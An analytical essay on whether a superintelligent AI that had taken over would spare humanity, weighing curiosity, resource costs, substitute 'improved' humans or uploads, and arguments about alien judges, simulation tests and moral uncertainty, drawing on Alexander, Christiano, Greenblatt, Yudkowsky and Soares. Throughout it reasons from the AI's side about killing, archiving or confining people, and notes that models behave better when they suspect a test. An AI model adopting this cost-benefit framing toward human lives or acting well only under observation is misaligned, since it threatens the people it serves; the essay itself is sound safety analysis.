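The blogger Scott Alexander objects in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or might make half of humanity miserable and keep the other half as a control group. Even if it began by studying happy people, it would eventually know a lot about them and want to study something else. He writes that scientists have built colonies for contented rats, but have also gone back to measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

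Alexander doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. The agent could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and simulate the rest. It might find that the most complex thing about us is how our fingerprints form, and grow a trillion fingers in vats. He expects a maximally curious superintelligence to scan everyone, destroy the originals, run simulations until it loses interest, and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

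Observation alone often can't show what causes what. A superintelligence that wanted to know whether poverty makes people more violent would learn faster by impoverishing a random half of its subjects. An interest in humans would therefore, by itself, give it at least as much reason to control them as to leave them free.

Alexander's second objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI the right kind of curiosity. Rewarding behavior that looks curious could produce an AI whose goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It would explore in training, but with enough power it might empty the solar system, because an empty one is easy to know completely. This danger applies to an agent that seeks complete knowledge. Orseau and colleagues' agent values only what it learns, so it would at least study things before destroying them.

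In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares object to the broader argument that an AI would keep humans because we provide something it values. They report that the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber believes an AI that liked to make things as simple as possible would come to love humans, because we are good at finding simple explanations. They put Musk's plan in the same category. To show the flaw in such arguments, they use the example of an AI that loves symmetry. Humans have symmetrical bodies and make a lot of wheels, but the AI could get more symmetry by rearranging our atoms or turning our cities into more productive wheel factories.

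Even if a superintelligence had an odd taste that only humans could satisfy, it would want the humans who satisfied it best, kept with as few resources as possible. Egg farmers need chickens, and the result is crowded factory farms and birds bred to lay faster. People who object to this care about the chickens as well as the eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would keep people alive, healthy and free only if it cared about them at least a little.

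That argument is convincing for an agent that wants as much as possible of one thing, but less so for a curious agent, which would want variety. After studying a billion similar stars, a curious agent would learn little from the next one. It could therefore keep a human civilization if humans were more interesting than whatever else it could do with the resources they used, even if they weren't the most interesting possible use of matter. But the agent could also get variety by creating new species and societies. Alexander wonders whether, after a thousand years of humans, it might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

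### What free humans would add

The value of information provides a test. An agent that keeps people only to learn from them should leave them free if

V(free) − V(alternative) > C(free) − C(alternative)

for every alternative, where V is the value of what it learns and C is what the option costs it. If a scan of everyone would teach it 99 percent as much, only the last 1 percent counts in favor of freedom.

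An archive could be small. A human brain has roughly 10^14 connections between its cells. If recording each one took 100 bits, a record of everyone's connections would take about 10^26 bits. That would fit into 10 kilograms of matter at one bit per atom, or 10,000 tons at one bit per million atoms. The record might leave out something important about how brains work, but the agent could keep frozen tissue or a few living people to check it against.

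For general facts about human behavior, it wouldn't need to observe many people. In a random sample of n people, the margin of error for a percentage is at most about 1/√n:

| People studied | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 percentage point |
| 1 million | 0.1 points |
| 8 billion | 0.001 points |

The difference between the last two rows would affect few decisions. Rare events are a better reason to keep many people. If someone with a new idea of the rarest kind is born once in every 100 million births, a population with a million births per generation will produce one about every 100 generations. In an open letter asking future AIs to spare us, Chakrabarti (2025) argues that a few people produce extraordinary insights and that the other billions sustain the civilization that makes those insights possible. But a superintelligence outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks,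 so it would probably have most of those ideas first.

Knowledge of humans would help the agent predict their behavior, which is useful while they can threaten it or work for it. But it wouldn't need those predictions if humans were gone, so they can't be its reason for keeping humans. Chakrabarti suggests a more lasting use for the knowledge, as evidence about other intelligent species the agent might meet. This is the best argument for keeping humans to study, because humanity is the only known example of a technological civilization that evolved. But a detailed archive and some experiments would provide much of the same evidence.

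Leaving people free would delay the agent. Suppose the delay is a month, which is longer than Greenblatt thinks likely. On Ord's figures, that would put about a quarter of a galaxy out of reach, or some 25 billion stars if the galaxy is a large one. For the delay to be worthwhile, an agent that valued every star equally would have to learn something from free people that it valued at least as much as those stars and couldn't learn from archived people. A curious agent that had seen enough stars might accept the delay, but most agents with other goals would not.

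An agent that wants to see how a civilization develops without outside influence has a reason to leave us alone, because interfering would spoil the data. But an observer this strict wouldn't cure our diseases or stop our wars, and it would still have to control our computers to prevent us from building a rival. So wanting to study humans gives an agent a good reason to make records of them, a weaker reason to keep some of them alive, and rarely any reason to leave everyone free.

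### The price of sparing everyone

An agent that cares about people for their own sake doesn't have to learn anything from them. Let w be the value it places on sparing humans and c the value of the resources it gives up to do so, both as shares of the value of everything it could ever have. It spares them if

w > c

The argument for hope is that c is tiny. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and he pointed out that humanity spends far more than that on many minor goals, including treating fictional characters well. He argued that minds form their preferences messily, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilization that made it.

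Greenblatt separates three things an AI might preserve. Keeping the Earth's environment intact would probably take less than a billionth of its resources. Keeping people's bodies alive, perhaps in shelters while the oceans boiled, would take less than that. Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains, might take about a trillionth. An AI willing to devote a ten-billionth of its resources to us might therefore preserve uploads but not the Earth's environment. If it thought uploads were just as good as living bodies, it would choose uploads however much it cared about us.

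A tiny share of an enormous total can still be a lot. If a month's delay loses the AI 25 billion stars, that is about three stars for each person alive. An AI that adds up the value of stars and lives would need more than slight concern for humans to accept the delay, because it would have to value each life at more than three stars.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. It would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people. The reader presents this as an AI that would slow its expansion to spare us. But on Ord's figures, and with 100 billion stars to a galaxy, a delay of about 14 minutes would lose it 8 million stars, so it would kill us if sparing us delayed it by even an hour.

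The result is very different for an agent with diminishing returns, such as the satiable agent from the discussion of expansion, which is half satisfied with a hundredth of a Sun. If it expected to control every reachable galaxy, a month's delay would reduce its utility by less than one part in 10^34 of the maximum, so almost any concern for humans would be enough for it to spare them. People are more like this agent than like one that values every star equally, which may be why Christiano's comparison with human spending seems natural. Whether slight concern would save us depends on how the AI's other wants level off, which nobody knows.

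Even when c is small, a slight motive to spare people would protect them from only some of the dangers. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50 percent. He thought the most likely cause was conflict between AIs, when a few days' delay could decide who wins. A weak AI might also kill people to make its threats believable, and an AI might have some other plan for the Earth or dislike us. In all these cases, sparing people would mean giving up much more than a billionth of what it could otherwise gain.

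None of the following estimates is based on data. Greenblatt guesses there is an 85 percent chance that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, partly because the AIs might never get around to acting on it, as large organizations often neglect their minor aims. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that the motive exists and is enough. After accounting for deaths from the takeover itself and other causes, he puts the chance of extinction at around 25 percent and expects about half of all people to die on average. The reader with the example about stars puts the chance that the AI would care even a little at only 10 to 15 percent. Levin expects people to fight back, and so thinks that either relatively few would die or everyone would.

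### Concern for something else

Soares agreed in his reply to Christiano that an AI might well care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". He didn't think this would save us, because the AI might build an improved version of us instead. He compared this with people who want to protect nature but, with enough power, might also want to end the suffering of wild animals. After making all the changes they wanted, they would no longer have the nature they started with.

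In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI picks up a slight preference for free people getting what they want, and devotes a billionth of the universe to it. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold us forever to the values of the 2020s, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous kind. It might also decide that physical bodies take up too much matter and put our digitized minds in a simulation, where the first people to master the system could rule everyone else permanently. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. They add that the AI's other preferences would interfere with this one, so it would probably want to edit the people it preserved.

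The agent will choose the option with the largest difference between w and c, so it isn't enough for w to be greater than c. If a billion cheerful simulations satisfy its concern as well as we do and use fewer resources, it will make the simulations. Greenblatt's reader expects any concern left over from a failed attempt at alignment to be satisfied this way, by crude copies of humans constantly praising the AI's work.

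Concern for particular individuals would be harder to satisfy with substitutes, just as someone who loves her brother doesn't want a better brother in his place. An AI that cared about the people it had dealt with, or about respecting their choices, would have no use for improved copies. Christiano's remark about the civilization that made the AI suggests this kind of concern, but he doesn't show that training would produce it. Soares's reply therefore shows that "we will be fine" doesn't follow from "it cares slightly", but not that an AI would care about the wrong thing. His claim that the right kind of concern is a very small target depends on his view of how unpredictable training is.

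What happens to people also depends on what exactly the agent cares about. If it cares about human life, it could keep people in shelters or zoos. If it cares about human minds, it could keep them running in an archive. Only caring about what people want gives it a reason to leave them free, and even then it might restrict them for their own safety.

### Cautious reasons to spare us

Some arguments for sparing us are meant to persuade an agent that doesn't care about humans at all. Chakrabarti collects many of them in his letter, which updates one that James D. Miller and colleagues wrote in 2023.

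One reason to spare humans is that the agent may someday meet other civilizations, which may judge it by how it treated its makers. They could already know about us from our radio signals. Suppose killing us could provoke hostility that loses the agent a thousandth of its resources. The agent should then accept a month's delay to spare us if the chance of such hostility is above about one in 60 million. That threshold is low, but the argument works only if the aliens would care about humans in particular and the agent couldn't deceive them. It also requires that nobody would punish the agent for sparing us, since what matters is how much more likely punishment is if it kills us than if it spares us. If the aliens were merely curious, an archive about humans would be enough. In a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most plausible story they know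 in which humans live on is that an AI sells its records of us to aliens, who run digital copies in a kind of zoo.

Some writers extend this to beings that the agent could never contact. If similar agents elsewhere reason in similar ways, the agent's decision to be kind may be evidence that they will be kind too, including to things it values. Christiano takes such arguments seriously, while Soares says they have looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has examined them. They would influence only an agent that treats what its choice reveals about distant agents as a reason to act.

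The agent might also be in a test. Its makers could have put it in a simulated world to see whether it would destroy humanity, or hidden safeguards where it can't find them. Current models already behave better in some experiments when they suspect a test. But the reward for passing has to be large enough. Suppose the testers would give a well-behaved agent one galaxy of 100 billion stars, and sparing humans in the real world would cost it 25 billion. If q is the probability that it is in a test, it should spare them only if

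q × 100 > (1 − q) × 25

so q has to be above 20 percent. If the testers would give it only one star, it should spare them only if it is almost certain that it is being tested.

The agent also has to guess what the testers want. In Chakrabarti's version, they reward kindness. In the Isaacson interview, Musk suggested that if our world is a simulation, whoever runs it would shut down dull simulations first. An agent that believed this might prefer an exciting war to a peaceful world. Chakrabarti's version is more plausible for a test designed by humans, because they would want to know whether the AI would spare them. But it would give no reason to spare humans to an agent that was sure its world was real, or that cared only about what happened inside it.

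The last reason is moral uncertainty. Chakrabarti asks the agent to consider that there may be a universal morality it hasn't discovered yet, and that destroying humanity would be hard to undo. This matters only to an agent that wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could discover such a morality and not be moved by it. A paperclip-maker would give up nothing for the chance of becoming a better moral agent. For an agent that wants to act morally, waiting is sensible because the delay takes a small share of its resources. An archive might preserve some of the same options with even fewer resources. But if killing turned out to be wrong, bringing people back from the archive wouldn't undo the wrong.
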